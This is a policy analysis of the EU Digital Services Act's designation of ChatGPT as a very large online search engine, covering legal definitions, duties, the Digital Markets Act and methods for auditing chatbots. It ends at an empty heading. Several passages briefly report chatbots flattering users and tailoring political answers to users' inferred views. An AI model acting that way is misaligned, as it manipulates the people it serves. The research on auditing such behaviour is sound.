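The Digital Services Act (DSA) deals with what online services do to their users and to public debate, whereas the competition cases over AI Overviews are about what Google owes publishers. The DSA dates from October 2022, a month before ChatGPT came out. Its strictest duties apply to services with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, about a tenth of the population. The European Commission must first designate such a service as a very large online platform (VLOP), like Facebook, or a very large online search engine (VLOSE), like Google Search.

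### The designation of ChatGPT

Companies have to publish their EU user numbers at least every six months. OpenAI counts the people who use ChatGPT's search feature. There were 11.2 million in October 2024 and an average of 41.3 million a month in the six months to March 2025, just below the threshold, according to The Decoder's *ChatGPT Search reaches approximately 41 million monthly users in the EU*. In October 2025 OpenAI reported 120.4 million. The next day, a Commission spokesperson said an assessment had begun (Euronews, 2025).

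That assessment took ten months. On 31 August 2026 the Commission designated ChatGPT as a VLOSE, and Reddit and the gaming service Roblox as VLOPs, according to its announcement, *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*. Search Engine Journal reports that OpenAI's latest published figure at the time was 159.1 million, for the six months to March 2026. The added duties apply four months after the Commission notifies the company, so from January 2027. A company that breaks them can be fined up to 6% of its worldwide annual revenue.

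OpenAI is unlikely to lose enough users to escape these duties. A designation ends only if the service stays below 45 million users for a whole year. OpenAI's *EU Digital Services Act (DSA)* reports 185.6 million for the six months to September 2026, so about three-quarters of them would have to stop using the search feature.

### Whether a service that writes answers is a search engine

ChatGPT's user numbers were clear by October 2025, but what kind of service it is under the DSA was less certain. Article 3(j), reproduced in EU Monitor's *Legal provisions of COM(2020)825* (2022), defines an online search engine as an intermediary service that lets people search "in principle, all websites" on any subject. The service must return "results in any format" where people can find information about what they asked for.

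In *Searching for Answers* (Verfassungsblog, 2026), Jacob Schaal, Maximilian Lenner and Tunmise Akinyemi rely on the words "any format" in Article 3(j), the DSA's definition of an online search engine. They read the definition functionally, looking at what a service does for its users instead of how it works inside. On this reading, someone who asks ChatGPT which pension funds invest in coal, and gets a paragraph based on six web pages, has searched the web even though they never saw a list. The three also point out that the Commission took a functional approach in December 2025, when it fined X €120 million under the DSA. But that decision concerned the meaning of "provider", and no court had yet applied Article 3(j) to generative AI when they wrote.

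Lorente and Gardhouse (2026), in *Between search and platform*, find better support for classifying ChatGPT search as a search engine in the EU's AI Act. One of its recitals (the explanatory notes before a law's articles) treats online chatbots that search the web and combine several sources into a single output as a way to provide an online search engine. EU legislators had therefore considered something very like ChatGPT search. To the objection that ChatGPT can't search sites that block OpenAI's crawler, Lorente and Gardhouse reply that the words "in principle" in the Digital Services Act's definition of a search engine allow for such gaps, and that Google indexes only about 400 billion documents out of trillions of pages.

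The Commission agreed, calling ChatGPT a "hybrid service" that counts as a search engine because it responds to prompts "including by searching the web" (quoted in Pinsent Masons' *ChatGPT designated as ‘very large online search engine’ in the EU*). This reasoning is convincing for answers that use a search.

The Verfassungsblog post is weaker where it uses economic harm to support its reading of the law. Under Article 33, designation depends on the type of service and the number of users. The post argues that harm to publishers also helps justify designation, citing research by the company TollBit which found that chatbots' click-through rates are 95.7% lower than those of traditional search. But a company would assess that harm after designation, and the harm doesn't affect whether its service counts as a search engine.

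#### The word "intermediary"

The DSA applies only to intermediary services, which transmit, cache or host information provided by their users. Marco Bassini of Tilburg University explains in Il Sole 24 Ore's *The Digital Services Act faces a (crucial) test from ChatGPT* that the law assumes an intermediary is essentially neutral about this content and so has no editorial responsibility for it. A search engine that links to other people's pages fits that description fairly well. A chatbot fits it less well because it writes its own text, and at some point compiling other people's material becomes editing.

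Lorente and Gardhouse try to solve this by looking at users' input. They argue that ChatGPT is a hosting service because it stores prompts and conversation histories, and that any search engine that keeps its users' queries is one too. They cite Hacker and colleagues for the opposing view that people ask a chatbot for information and hardly provide any. They also concede that ChatGPT's answers don't count as hosted content. Their argument therefore brings ChatGPT under the DSA because of users' prompts, although most of the risks they describe come from its answers. A court could accept this argument, but it might well find it strained.

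The label could also affect who is liable for a harmful answer. In *Why the EU called ChatGPT a search engine, not a platform*, Stan (2026) argues that calling ChatGPT a platform would have given OpenAI "safe harbour", which protects companies from liability for content their users upload. The platform label would at least have helped OpenAI claim this protection, but Article 6 protects a host only for information "provided by a recipient of the service". OpenAI would have found it hard to argue that its users had provided the text its own model wrote.

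### Answers that use no search

OpenAI's user count covers ChatGPT's search feature, but the designation is for "ChatGPT". Lorente and Gardhouse cite a press report that ChatGPT uses search for 46% of queries. If that is roughly right, more than half of its answers come from the model alone, and it is unclear whether the new duties apply to those answers.

Stan reports that Politico takes a narrow view, under which the DSA should cover a request to name the candidates in a local election but may not cover a conversation about whom to vote for. That would exclude the conversation more likely to influence a vote. This view would also be hard to apply, because the same conversation can move in and out of search. For example, ChatGPT might search when the user asks what a candidate said last week, then discuss the candidate's tax policy from its training alone.

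Lorente and Gardhouse would count every ChatGPT user, partly because ChatGPT decides for itself when to search. They add that a model's parameters work much like an index, which matters because Article 3(q) counts people who see information "indexed and presented" by the search engine. This stretches the word "indexed" too far, because a model's parameters don't lead back to a document as an index does.

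Vermeulen and Lemoine make a more modest argument in *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* (2026). Article 34 requires a designated company to assess the risks of its service "and its related systems, including algorithmic systems", and they think the chat function may be one of those systems. They acknowledge that a designation can cover only part of a service. The Commission designated Snapchat for its social networking, for example, but not for its messaging.

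Snapchat's messages and public posts are fairly separate, though. In ChatGPT, the same model chats, decides whether to search, writes the queries and turns the results into prose. OpenAI can hardly assess the risks of its search answers without assessing that model, and a tendency to flatter users will also appear in answers without citations. Vermeulen and Lemoine's reading therefore seems better for risk assessment. It wouldn't extend the rules on profiling or advertising to ordinary chat, because the articles containing those rules don't mention related systems.

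Some companies can count their search users and chatbot users separately. DuckDuckGo's *Digital Services Act (EU 2022/2065)* reports 22.2 million monthly EU users for its search engine and 0.6 million for its chatbot, Duck.ai, in June 2026. OpenAI would find this harder because one conversation can contain both answers that use search and answers that don't.

ChatGPT may also be partly a platform. Paying users can build custom versions, called GPTs, and publish them for others to find. Lorente and Gardhouse argue that this meets the DSA's definition of an online platform, a service that stores its users' information and disseminates it to the public at their request. There are no public figures for how many people in the EU use these GPTs, so nobody outside OpenAI can tell whether the number is near the DSA's threshold of 45 million.

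### Which duties fit a chatbot

Several of the DSA's duties apply only to platforms, so the Commission's choice of label matters a great deal.

| Article | Duty | Who has to comply |
|---|---|---|
| 26 | Label advertisements and don't target them using sensitive personal data | Online platforms |
| 27 | Disclose the main criteria that recommender systems use | Online platforms |
| 34 and 35 | Assess systemic risks and reduce them | VLOPs and VLOSEs |
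| 38 | Offer an option without profiling for each recommender system | VLOPs and VLOSEs that use recommender systems |
| 39 | Keep a public repository of advertisements | VLOPs and VLOSEs that show advertisements |

#### Assessing and reducing risks

Articles 34 and 35 fit a chatbot best because they don't depend on lists or posts. OpenAI has to assess any systemic risk, meaning a risk to society as a whole, that arises from how ChatGPT works or how people use it. The law names four groups of risks: the spread of illegal content; harm to fundamental rights, including media pluralism; harm to elections and public security; and harm to health, minors and well-being. Most possible harms of chatbots fall into one of these groups. Sycophancy can harm well-being, and a political slant that reaches millions of people could affect elections. Vermeulen and Lemoine think the assessment should also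 cover how ChatGPT's citations affect publishers' visibility.

It is harder to determine when OpenAI must assess these risks. It must finish its first assessment by January 2027 and repeat it at least once a year. It must also do one before it deploys "functionalities that are likely to have a critical impact" on the risks. Memory and an agent that sends emails are clearly functionalities, but a retrained model behind the same text box may not be. The GPT-4o update of April 2025 added no button or menu, but it changed how ChatGPT treated people in distress. If such updates don't count as functionalities, the next one could go unassessed for up to a year, but if every update counts, OpenAI will be writing assessments almost continuously. The law firm Slaughter and May notes that AI companies have little guidance on this. One workable compromise would be to run a fixed set of tests before every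 release and do a full assessment whenever the results change substantially.

Once OpenAI has found a risk, Article 35 requires "reasonable, proportionate and effective" measures against it. Most of the article's examples of such measures also apply to chatbots. OpenAI could change its reward signals or system instructions, or give users more information about sources. Bassini suggests that the Commission could require emergency mechanisms for users in immediate danger.

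Some of the DSA's example measures don't transfer well to chatbots. The DSA defines content moderation as action against material "provided by recipients of the service", so a chatbot's refusal to write something doesn't count. Trusted flaggers, the organisations whose reports of illegal content platforms must give priority, have little to flag when each answer reaches one person. These mismatches matter little, because a company can choose measures that aren't on the list. That freedom is also a weakness, since OpenAI identifies its own risks and picks its own remedies before any independent auditor or researcher checks them.

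#### Disclosing the ranking criteria

Article 27 requires online platforms to explain in their terms and conditions which criteria matter most in their recommender systems, and why. Burges Salmon's *When a Chatbot Becomes a Search Engine* lists transparency about recommender systems among the duties of all three newly designated services. But Article 27 covers only online platforms, so as worded it applies to Reddit and not to ChatGPT's search feature. The best argument that it also applies to search engines is that Article 38, which does cover them, begins "In addition to the requirements set out in Article 27". This may show that the drafters thought search engines already had to comply with Article 27, but it is a weak basis for imposing a duty.

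If Article 27 did apply, OpenAI could describe how it ranks web pages in more detail than the "multiple factors" it mentions now. Explaining how ChatGPT decides what to include in an answer would be harder. X can publish the weight its ranking gives to a reply, but no such number determines whether ChatGPT mentions that a heat pump is noisy. OpenAI could instead describe its reward signals and system instructions, which would tell users more than a list of ranking factors. ChatGPT's public GPTs are a simpler case because, if they form a platform, Article 27 covers any system that decides which of them to show first, even if the platform has fewer than 45 million users.

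#### Whether an answer is a recommendation

Article 3(s) of the DSA defines a recommender system as an automated system "used by an online platform" to suggest "specific information" to users or to prioritise that information. The definition includes suggestions made "as a result of a search" and any other way of determining the "relative order or prominence of information displayed".

Because the definition refers to online platforms, a literal reading means that a search engine can never use a recommender system unless it is also a platform. Article 38 would then have almost no effect on the search engines it covers. The drafting history suggests an oversight. In a Council of the EU text from September 2022, Article 38 applied only to platforms. The version adopted a month later added search engines to Article 38 but left the definition unchanged. A court would probably try to give the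 addition some effect, but the literal wording would support OpenAI.

Suppose a court did extend the definition to search engines, and someone asks ChatGPT which heat pump suits an old house. ChatGPT retrieves pages and chooses some over others, which is prioritising information as a result of a search. It then shows links to a few of them, which affects their prominence. Both of these steps fit the definition well.

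The definition of a recommender system fits the prose of the answer less well. The answer may praise one heat pump in its first sentence and mention another only at the end, which gives the first more prominence and is a recommendation in everyday language. But "specific information" seems to mean items that existed before the system selected them, such as posts, products or pages, whereas ChatGPT has just written these sentences. The case for applying the definition is weakest when ChatGPT answers without a search, because it has retrieved no items to put in order. Bassini also thinks the law needs to be clearer about when a chatbot contains a recommender system, and warns that the answer could seriously affect the business of any company whose chatbot personalises its replies.

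A court could reasonably decide that the definition covers the pages and links a chatbot selects but not the prose it writes. Users would then have a right to sources chosen without profiling, but the chatbot could still adapt its wording to their politics. Much of the personalisation that researchers have found is in the wording. For example, ChatGPT told simulated conservatives and liberals the same basic facts about illegal voting in 2020, but worded them more gently for conservatives.

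#### Whether switching memory off is enough

Article 38 requires at least one option that doesn't use profiling, which data protection law defines as automated processing of personal data to evaluate things about a person, such as their interests, behaviour or location. In ChatGPT, the obvious candidate for such an option is the switch that turns memory off.

Switching memory off removes one source of profiling. ChatGPT would no longer add "vegan" to a restaurant search because of something the user said in March. But it could still use their location and any standing instructions they had written, and it could work out a lot from the current conversation. GPT-5.5 shifted its position on abortion towards that of Timoneda's simulated users, and switching memory off wouldn't have prevented this, because they revealed their politics within a single conversation.

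A chatbot can adapt to a conversation without profiling the user. If someone writes that they are vegan and asks where to eat, using that fact is part of answering the question. But if they complain about taxes and the chatbot then describes immigration policy in conservative terms, it has effectively evaluated their politics. Both responses come from reading the earlier messages, so a simple switch can't allow one and block the other. The strictest solution would be to treat every message as the first, but then users couldn't ask follow-up questions.

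Judging the option by its results would be more practical. When it is switched on, people who reveal different politics should get essentially the same answer to the same political question. OpenAI could test this before launch, and outsiders could repeat the test. A compliant option would then include turning memory off, along with instructions or training that stop the model from adapting to a user's inferred views.

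Even a good option might change little, because Article 38 doesn't require companies to make it the default. About three-quarters of the people in Gauthier and colleagues' experiment on X had been using the default ranked feed. Still, the duty matters to companies. When Amazon challenged its designation, it asked the court to annul this duty even if it upheld the designation (*Amazon EU Sarl v Commission*, 2025).

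#### Keeping a record of advertisements

Slaughter and May reports that OpenAI began showing advertisements in ChatGPT in 31 European countries shortly before the designation. Under Article 39, OpenAI will have to publish each advertisement in a searchable repository, along with who paid for it, when it ran, how many people it reached and which groups it targeted. Each entry must stay public until a year after the advertisement last appeared.

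The record of advertisements that Article 39 requires works well for advertisements that are separate from the answer, as OpenAI says its advertisements are. A paid mention inside an answer would be harder to record, because the chatbot could word it differently for each user. The DSA's definition of an advertisement refers only to online platforms, so Article 39 has the same drafting problem as Article 38. A court would probably resolve it the same way.

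The gap in Article 26 is more serious. The article bans platforms from targeting advertisements with profiles based on sensitive data, such as someone's health or political opinions. Article 28 bans them from using profiles to target advertisements at people they know to be minors. As worded, neither ban covers search engines. People tell chatbots about their illnesses and debts more readily than they would post about them, so such bans would be most useful for chatbots. Data protection law still limits what OpenAI can do with this information, and OpenAI has to consider its advertising system when it assesses risks, but a company's own risk assessment protects people much less than a ban would.

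### AI Overviews, Grok and other assistants

Google's AI Overviews don't need their own designation because they are part of Google Search, which the Commission had already designated as a very large online search engine (VLOSE). Google must therefore already assess and reduce the risks they pose. Classifying a hybrid service is also much less of a problem here, since an AI Overview appears only in response to a search. The dispute over whether a written answer is a recommendation affects Google as much as OpenAI.

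The same kind of model can fall under different rules depending on where people use it. A Commission source quoted in Agence Europe's *ChatGPT could soon be designated as a very large online platform* said that ChatGPT is like a search engine, but that the conclusion would have been different if it were part of a social network, as Grok is. X is a platform, so it meets the reference to platforms in Article 3(s), and the bans in Articles 26 and 28 apply to it. Someone who asks Grok about an election on X may therefore have more protection from targeted advertising than someone who asks ChatGPT the same question.

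After ChatGPT, the Commission could designate other assistants that search the web once they have enough users. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president, said it "will not hesitate" to designate services that reach the threshold, Burges Salmon reports. A popular chatbot that never searched the web would be much harder to classify, because neither the Commission's reasoning nor its method of counting users would cover it, no matter how much people relied on it for information.

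### The Digital Markets Act

The Digital Markets Act (DMA) is a separate competition law that restricts "gatekeepers", companies that control an important route between businesses and their customers. For example, it forbids them to favour their own products in search rankings. Its list of services includes online search engines but not generative AI, so Vermeulen and Lemoine think that gatekeeper status for OpenAI is no longer far-fetched, though they say the test for it is more demanding than the one ChatGPT has just passed.

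The DMA requires more than a large number of users. The company must have a significant impact on the EU market and an entrenched position, and its service must be an important gateway for businesses. The law presumes all this if the company is large enough by turnover or market value and the service has had at least 45 million monthly users and 10,000 yearly business users for three years. ChatGPT search had 41.3 million users in early 2025, so it couldn't yet have met the three-year condition. The Commission can also designate a company without that presumption after a market investigation, but it must then show that the company's position is entrenched or soon will be.

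### Cost and legal certainty

Critics of the DSA object to its cost. The Verfassungsblog post, which supports designation, gives estimates for one large platform that range from $150 million (CCIA Research Center) to €260 million a year (Bertelsmann Stiftung). Even the higher figure would be a small share of OpenAI's revenue, though the burden on a smaller competitor would be much greater. One study found that after the EU's data protection law took effect, profits fell by 12.1% at small IT firms and by 4.6% at large ones. But that law applied to companies of every size, while the DSA's strictest duties apply only to services with at least 45 million users. Those duties might still be very expensive for a growing European chatbot when it reached the threshold.

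Enforcement is also slow. DSA investigations typically take 18 to 24 months, according to the same post, so a case that began in January 2027 would probably end between July 2028 and January 2029. OpenAI has changed ChatGPT's default model several times since the spring of 2025, so the model under investigation might have been gone for a year by the time the Commission reached a decision. A fine could still deter the company, but it would come too late for the people who had used that model. The Commission is also a political body, and American pressure not to enforce the law against American companies may slow it further.

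Legal uncertainty is the better objection. Vermeulen and Lemoine point out that OpenAI's own transparency reports had treated ChatGPT as a search engine since 2024, so the company had reason to expect that label. But only four months before a deadline, it is still unclear whether the duties cover ordinary chat, whether prose can be a recommendation and which model updates need an assessment. OpenAI also has to comply with the AI Act, whose duties Burges Salmon expects to overlap, and perhaps conflict, with the DSA's.

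The Commission could settle some of this, because Article 35 lets it issue guidelines on how to reduce particular risks. For example, it could set out the tests it expects before a model update. But it can't use guidelines to change the definitions of a recommender system and an advertisement, or to extend the bans on targeted advertising to search engines. The European Parliament and the Council would have to amend the Act to make those changes, and companies that want a weaker law could use the process to ask for one.

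## How outsiders can audit a chatbot

The DSA leaves OpenAI to identify ChatGPT's risks and choose its own remedies, so it matters whether anyone else can check its work. Researchers have been checking feeds and search engines for more than a decade, but most of their methods rely on something a chatbot lacks, such as public posts or a list of results that two people can compare.

### How researchers audited feeds and search engines

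Sock-puppet audits offer the most control. If two invented accounts differ only in the articles they have clicked on, any consistent difference in what they are shown must come from those clicks. But researchers have to program the accounts to behave the way they think people behave. Browser extensions avoid this problem by recording what volunteers see. Milli and colleagues studied Twitter this way, and Robertson and colleagues studied Google, but extensions mostly miss what people do on their phones. In a data donation, people download their records from a company, as EU data protection law entitles them to do, and pass them on to researchers. These records can cover years of use on every device, but they contain only what the company logged, and volunteers may not be typical.

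Researchers have usually needed a company's help to change what people see inside its app. Meta helped in 2020, but changed its ranking during the experiment without announcing it. The project's independent observer concluded that laws such as the DSA are indispensable, according to *Research Opportunities and Challenges of the EU's Digital Services Act* (Pierri, Araujo and colleagues, 2025). When Pierri and colleagues met with platforms, company representatives suggested an even weaker arrangement called "independence by permission", in which researchers state hypotheses and the platform tests them. Researchers would then have little chance of noticing another unannounced change.

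Companies have also withdrawn access they once gave freely. Researchers used CrowdTangle, a tool owned by Meta, to see which public posts were spreading on Facebook and Instagram, until Meta closed it in August 2024. Twitter ended free use of its API in 2023 and now charges high fees. TikTok offers researchers an API, but *If at first you don't succeed* (Goanta and Iamnitchi, 2026) calls it incomplete and buggy. Rival AI developers also want the same data for training, which gives companies a newer reason to restrict access.

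### Three routes under the DSA

The DSA legally requires the largest services to provide some of this access. Article 40(12) covers data that is "publicly accessible in their online interface", as quoted in Hannes Snellman's *Art. 40 DSA*. Researchers apply directly to the company. They must be independent of commercial interests, disclose their funding, protect the data and need it to study systemic risks in the EU. Both universities and non-profit organisations can apply.

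Article 40(4) covers data that isn't public. According to Germany's Weizenbaum Institute, this can include people's recommendation histories and a company's internal documents. National regulators called Digital Services Coordinators vet the applicants, who must belong to a research organisation and promise to publish their results free of charge. Applicants can apply to the regulator in their own country, but the regulator in the country where the company has its EU base decides. For most large services, this is Ireland's Coimisiún na Meán. The deciding regulator has 80 working days to reject the application or send the company a formal request, though it can extend the deadline if it gives reasons.

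Article 37 requires an independent audit at least once a year. The company chooses and pays the auditor, usually a large accounting or consulting firm, and must give it access to all relevant data and premises. The auditor gives a positive or negative opinion on whether the company has met its duties, and the company publishes the report with confidential parts removed.

An auditor could examine ChatGPT's reward signals long before any researcher is likely to. But the auditor checks compliance with the DSA, and can judge OpenAI's own risk assessment thorough without testing whether ChatGPT flatters people. OpenAI's first audit is also unlikely to be due before early 2028, a year after the company's DSA duties begin.

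### How the routes have worked

Article 40(12) has the longest record, and companies have applied it very differently. X rejected about three-quarters of applications while TikTok approved about three-quarters, according to Snurblog, the media scholar Axel Bruns's blog. The Commission has opened proceedings against X, AliExpress, Meta and TikTok, partly over suspected failures to share public data. The European Centre for Algorithmic Transparency's *FAQs* (2025) report that AliExpress made binding commitments in June 2025, and that the Commission reached preliminary findings against Meta and TikTok that October.

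So far, the Commission has fined only X for restricting researchers' access to data. The €120 million fine, issued on 5 December 2025, was the first penalty under the DSA. It also covered X's paid blue ticks, which the Commission considered deceptive, and its poor advertising repository. The Commission found that researchers could no longer collect the data independently and that X's application procedure was full of obstacles, according to the European Audiovisual Observatory's *European Commission fines X €120 million under the Digital Services Act*. X had 90 working days to fix the problems with data access. The fine was lower than expected, Bloomberg Government's *Musk’s X Fined as EU Escalates Free-Speech Clash With US* (2025) reports, and it came 17 months after the Commission's preliminary findings.

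Article 40(4) has produced even less. It should have taken effect in February 2024, but researchers couldn't use it until the end of October 2025, when the Commission's detailed rules came into force. The law firm Mason Hayes & Curran describes a survey in which 103 researchers planned a total of 602 applications in the first year. By 19 May 2026, after nearly seven months, regulators had received 49 applications, according to the European Commission's *Commission holds roundtable on data access for vetted researchers* (2026).

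Goanta and Iamnitchi's experience may explain some of the shortfall. On the day the portal opened, their team applied for TikTok data on paid political content in Romania's 2024 presidential election. The Irish regulator, Coimisiún na Meán, rejected the application in February 2026 because it failed five of the seven criteria. The team hadn't justified the data and time frames well enough, or shown that its security was adequate. It also couldn't prove that its members worked at universities, because it had sent documents in a language the regulator doesn't accept. Goanta and Iamnitchi had prepared the application like a grant proposal. They now think researchers should treat applying as a legal procedure and involve their university's lawyers and data protection officer from the start.

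In September 2026, Katrin Weller of the German research institute GESIS told a conference that regulators had not yet approved any applications (Bruns, 2026, *Making Meaningful Use of the EU's Digital Services Act*).

#### AlgorithmWatch's request to Google

AlgorithmWatch, a non-profit that studies automated systems, made one of those applications in the first week of the new rules. It asked for data on Google's AI Overviews, which are AI-written answers to searches. AlgorithmWatch explains in *Are Google AI Overviews killing media pluralism?* that it wants to know how many people still visit websites after a search and how many stay on Google and read the summary. It sent the application to the German regulator, which can give only an initial assessment because Google's EU base is in Ireland.

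Accounts differ on what happened next. On 4 September 2026 Vermeulen and Lemoine wrote that AlgorithmWatch was "already using" its vetted access to investigate AI Overviews. If Weller's statement 12 days later was right, AlgorithmWatch had only applied, and after almost eleven months it still had no data from Google through vetted access.

*No Cure Without Evidence?* (Radsch, 2026) cites a study by Saharsh Agarwal and Ananya Sen, which found that AI Overviews cut clicks to publishers by 40% without measurably improving how people rated their searches. Radsch works for the Open Markets Institute, which campaigns against monopolies, and argues that competition authorities should act on the finding.

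### Why chatbots are harder to audit

Article 40(12) covers only public data, and most of what ChatGPT produces appears in private conversations, so researchers can collect little of it. They could ask for the public listings of custom GPTs, or for conversations that users have chosen to publish. Vermeulen and Lemoine see the article as a gain because it also helps people without vetted status. It does help them, but it gives them more to study on X, where it covers posts that millions of people have read, than on ChatGPT.

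A bolder reading would treat ChatGPT's answers as publicly accessible because anybody can ask for one. That could give researchers a right to send it automated questions, which chatbot companies' terms often forbid. But the article requires companies to give access to data, and an answer doesn't exist until someone asks the question. A more modest request would be for a list of the websites ChatGPT cites most often in each country. This would be the nearest equivalent to the regular lists of most-viewed content that AlgorithmWatch and its partners requested from six platforms in October 2025. OpenAI could still object that each citation appeared on only one user's screen.

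Chatbot auditors also lack the baseline used in feed audits. Milli and colleagues could subtract the anger in a chronological feed from the anger in a ranked one, but every chatbot answer involves selection. Researchers have to choose a substitute baseline, and their choice determines what they measure. Comparing ChatGPT with a page of search results shows what people gain or lose by switching. Comparing it with the same model without memory shows the effect of personalisation, and comparing it with last month's version shows the effect of an update.

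Researchers can use software to send a chatbot thousands of questions through an API, but the answers may differ from those in the app. In *Large-Scale, Longitudinal Study of Large Language Models During the 2024 US Election*, Cen, Ilyas and colleagues (2025) explain that companies often give the app further training, its own instructions and extra safeguards. They used APIs anyway, partly because the apps strictly limited how many questions a user could ask. A sensible check would be to put a sample of the questions to both the app and the API. If both cite the same sources at similar rates, researchers can have more confidence in the API results.

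Memory causes a further problem because an audit's own questions can affect later answers. After fifty questions about abortion, the fifty-first answer may reflect what the chatbot has stored about the person asking. Cen and colleagues concluded that a fair test of the apps would have required new accounts every day, which they couldn't afford. Switching memory off now makes a clean test much easier, but that test can't measure how memory affects answers.

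### How many times to ask

Because a chatbot's answers and sources vary from run to run, a single answer is weak evidence about what other people will see. Suppose a researcher wants to know how often ChatGPT cites the BBC when people ask about a particular election. The number of runs needed is

n = 1.96² × p(1 − p) / d²

where p is the true citation rate, d is the margin of error and 1.96 is the value for 95% confidence. If the rate is about 50% and the researcher wants to be within five percentage points, n is 3.84 × 0.25 / 0.0025, or about 385 runs.

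Finding something rare is a different problem. If a chatbot cites a conspiracy website in 2% of its answers, the chance of seeing it at least once in n runs is

1 − 0.98ⁿ

If a chatbot cites a website in 2% of its answers to a question, an auditor who asks the question 149 times has a 95% chance of seeing the website at least once. A journalist who asks it ten times has an 18% chance, and could honestly report that the chatbot never cites the website. If a million people asked the same question, about 20,000 of them would see it.

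| Aim | Runs of one question |
|---|---|
| See a source with a 2% citation rate at least once, with 95% probability | 149 |
| Estimate a 50% citation rate to within five points | 385 |
| Have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 50% to 55% | About 1,560 before the change and 1,560 after |

These numbers apply to one question, one kind of user and one version of the chatbot. An audit with 20 questions, five user profiles and four dates would need 154,000 runs (385 × 20 × 5 × 4). At one question a minute in the app, this would take 107 days without a break. It is feasible through an API.

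Researchers who want to know how often ChatGPT cites the BBC on political questions in general should ask 385 different questions once each, because asking one question 385 times gives a precise answer about that question alone. They would still need to repeat some of the questions to learn how much the answers vary by chance.

Many APIs also let researchers make the answers more repeatable by lowering the temperature, a setting that controls how much randomness goes into the choice of words. Cen and colleagues set it to zero for most models. But users of the app don't get zero-temperature answers. If a chatbot would normally cite a source 40% of the time, a test at zero temperature might find that it always cites the source or never does.

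### Simulated users, repeated questions and donated logs

A sock puppet used to audit a chatbot has to hold a conversation. Timoneda sent every system the same scripted messages. The improvised users in *AI Pandering* sound more like real people, but each conversation is different, which adds noise. To test memory, researchers would have to build up each account over several weeks before asking the test questions. They would also need several accounts per profile, since the answer to one test question could influence the answer to the next.

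Simulated users can show that a chatbot treats two kinds of people differently, but they can't show how many people of each kind there are or what those people ask.

#### Sixteen million election answers

AlgorithmWatch's searches show why auditors should repeat their tests over time. In September 2025, it easily got AI Overviews about the German government, including several that named Olaf Scholz as chancellor months after he had left office. A few weeks later, Overviews on politics had become harder to find. AlgorithmWatch had joined a complaint to the German regulator in the meantime, but it couldn't tell whether Google had changed the system in response or for another reason.

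Cen and colleagues designed their study, which began at MIT, to catch such changes. They wrote 573 questions about the 2024 US presidential election and asked each in 22 ways, once plainly and 21 times with additions such as "I am a Democrat" or "Explain your reasoning". They put the resulting 12,606 questions to 12 models almost every day from July to November and collected about 16 million answers (Kulp, 2025, *MIT researchers studied 16 million election-related AI responses*). This cost $33,482, or about a fifth of a cent per answer.

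Changes in a chatbot's answers about an election are difficult to interpret because the answers should change when the news does. Cen and colleagues therefore included questions whose answers should stay the same, such as how a candidate voted in the years before 2024, and asked a few questions on mathematics and medicine every week. News of a debate may explain a changed answer about a candidate's controversies, but if answers about old voting records change on the same day, somebody has probably changed the model. Most of the models also had no internet access, so the news could not have directly changed their answers.

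To compare so many answers, the researchers used software that turns each one into a list of 384 numbers representing its meaning. They measured how far apart two lists, u and v, were by their cosine distance:

distance = 1 − (u · v) / (‖u‖ ‖v‖)

The distance is 0 when the two lists point in the same direction and 1 when they are at right angles. The distance shows that an answer has changed but not whether it has become more accurate or more biased, so people still have to read a sample of the answers.

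Cen and colleagues found both gradual drift and sudden shifts in the models' answers. Some shifts matched updates that companies had announced, while others had no known explanation. The changes were often mild, but they lasted and affected many questions. Every model also changed its answers to some degree when the user stated their politics or ethnicity.

The models are now old, and the answers were short because the researchers asked for no more than 100 words. The method is less dated. Chara Podimata, one of the researchers, told Kulp that studies like this should become a staple of every American election. They need to start well before the vote, because outsiders can't go back and question last month's model. That is also a good reason to publish the answers, as Cen and colleagues did, since others may later find better ways to analyse them.

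#### Donated conversations

ChatGPT users can export their conversations and donate them to researchers. Unlike tests with simulated users, these logs show what people really ask, how long they talk and which sources the answers cited. Researchers can also repeat the real questions with a blank profile.

Donating conversations is much riskier than donating a list of watched videos, however. Conversations may describe an illness or a marriage, and they often contain details about other people who never agreed to take part. Donors may also delete the chats they find embarrassing, which could include the most important ones. One safer design would use software on the donor's computer to extract only the cited websites and a broad topic, so the text never leaves the machine.

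Logs also leave out the pages that ChatGPT read but didn't cite, and the answers a different version would have given. At a workshop on Article 40(4), several researchers proposed combining donated data with the company's own records, according to the DSA Observatory's *Workshop Report*.

### What only the company knows

OpenAI can count citations and clicks across all its users, which no panel of volunteers can match. It also has the results of its A/B tests. Weller reports that researchers have asked platforms for this kind of data.

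Results from A/B tests would help AlgorithmWatch more than the figures it requested. If Google disclosed how many people click after seeing an AI Overview, the number would have the same weakness as Pew's, because Google doesn't show Overviews at random. A test that withheld Overviews from randomly chosen users would avoid this weakness. Google may well have run one, but outsiders can't easily request results from a test they don't know about.

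The main practical difficulty with Article 40(4) is that researchers have to name specific data without knowing what exists. Companies should publish catalogues of their data, but Weller calls the ones so far underdeveloped and highly superficial. The law also doesn't define "data". *Regulating a floating signifier* (Annabell, 2026) argues that companies exploit this by narrowing the word to predefined, aggregated datasets. Many researchers at the DSA Observatory's workshop wanted "data" to include internal policies and design decisions. They also suggested starting with an exploratory request and using the results to write a better one, much as journalists do with freedom of information laws.

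Researchers who study ChatGPT have a small advantage because OpenAI has described some of what it measures. In its account of the GPT-4o failure, OpenAI mentions thumbs-up ratings and the usage patterns it checks in A/B tests, so researchers applying for data can ask for those by name.

#### Privacy and trade secrets

Companies have told the Commission that their data is highly sensitive and that researchers might handle it carelessly. Weller points out that the same companies regularly sell data. Still, the worry has some basis, since in the Cambridge Analytica scandal a political consultancy obtained the data of millions of Facebook users from an academic's app.

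Trade secrets are a weaker reason to refuse researchers access to data. The European Centre for Algorithmic Transparency says that commercial considerations can change how a company provides the data but shouldn't automatically block access. For example, researchers might have to analyse the data in a secure environment and take away only their results. The company can ask the regulator to amend a request or join a mediation, but the regulator still decides.

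A competition case shows how precisely regulators can specify search data. Under the Digital Markets Act, Google must share anonymised data on rankings, queries, clicks and views with rival search engines. In July 2026 the European Commission specified this data field by field, according to PPC Land. The Commission's *Alphabet specification proceedings* explains that chatbots that offer search can receive the data too. Google has appealed, arguing that the decision would expose people's private search history "without sufficient anonymization", as quoted in *Google Appeals European Commission's DMA Requirement To Share Search History Data* (Schwartz, 2026).

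The privacy objection is serious, even though Google also has an interest in keeping its data from rivals. A search for a rare disease and a small village can identify someone without their name, and a conversation usually reveals far more than a search. Academics can't use this programme in any case, because Google requires applicants to run a search service with at least 50,000 monthly users in the EU. OpenAI may therefore be able to get data about Google's users that a university can't.

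### A workable request

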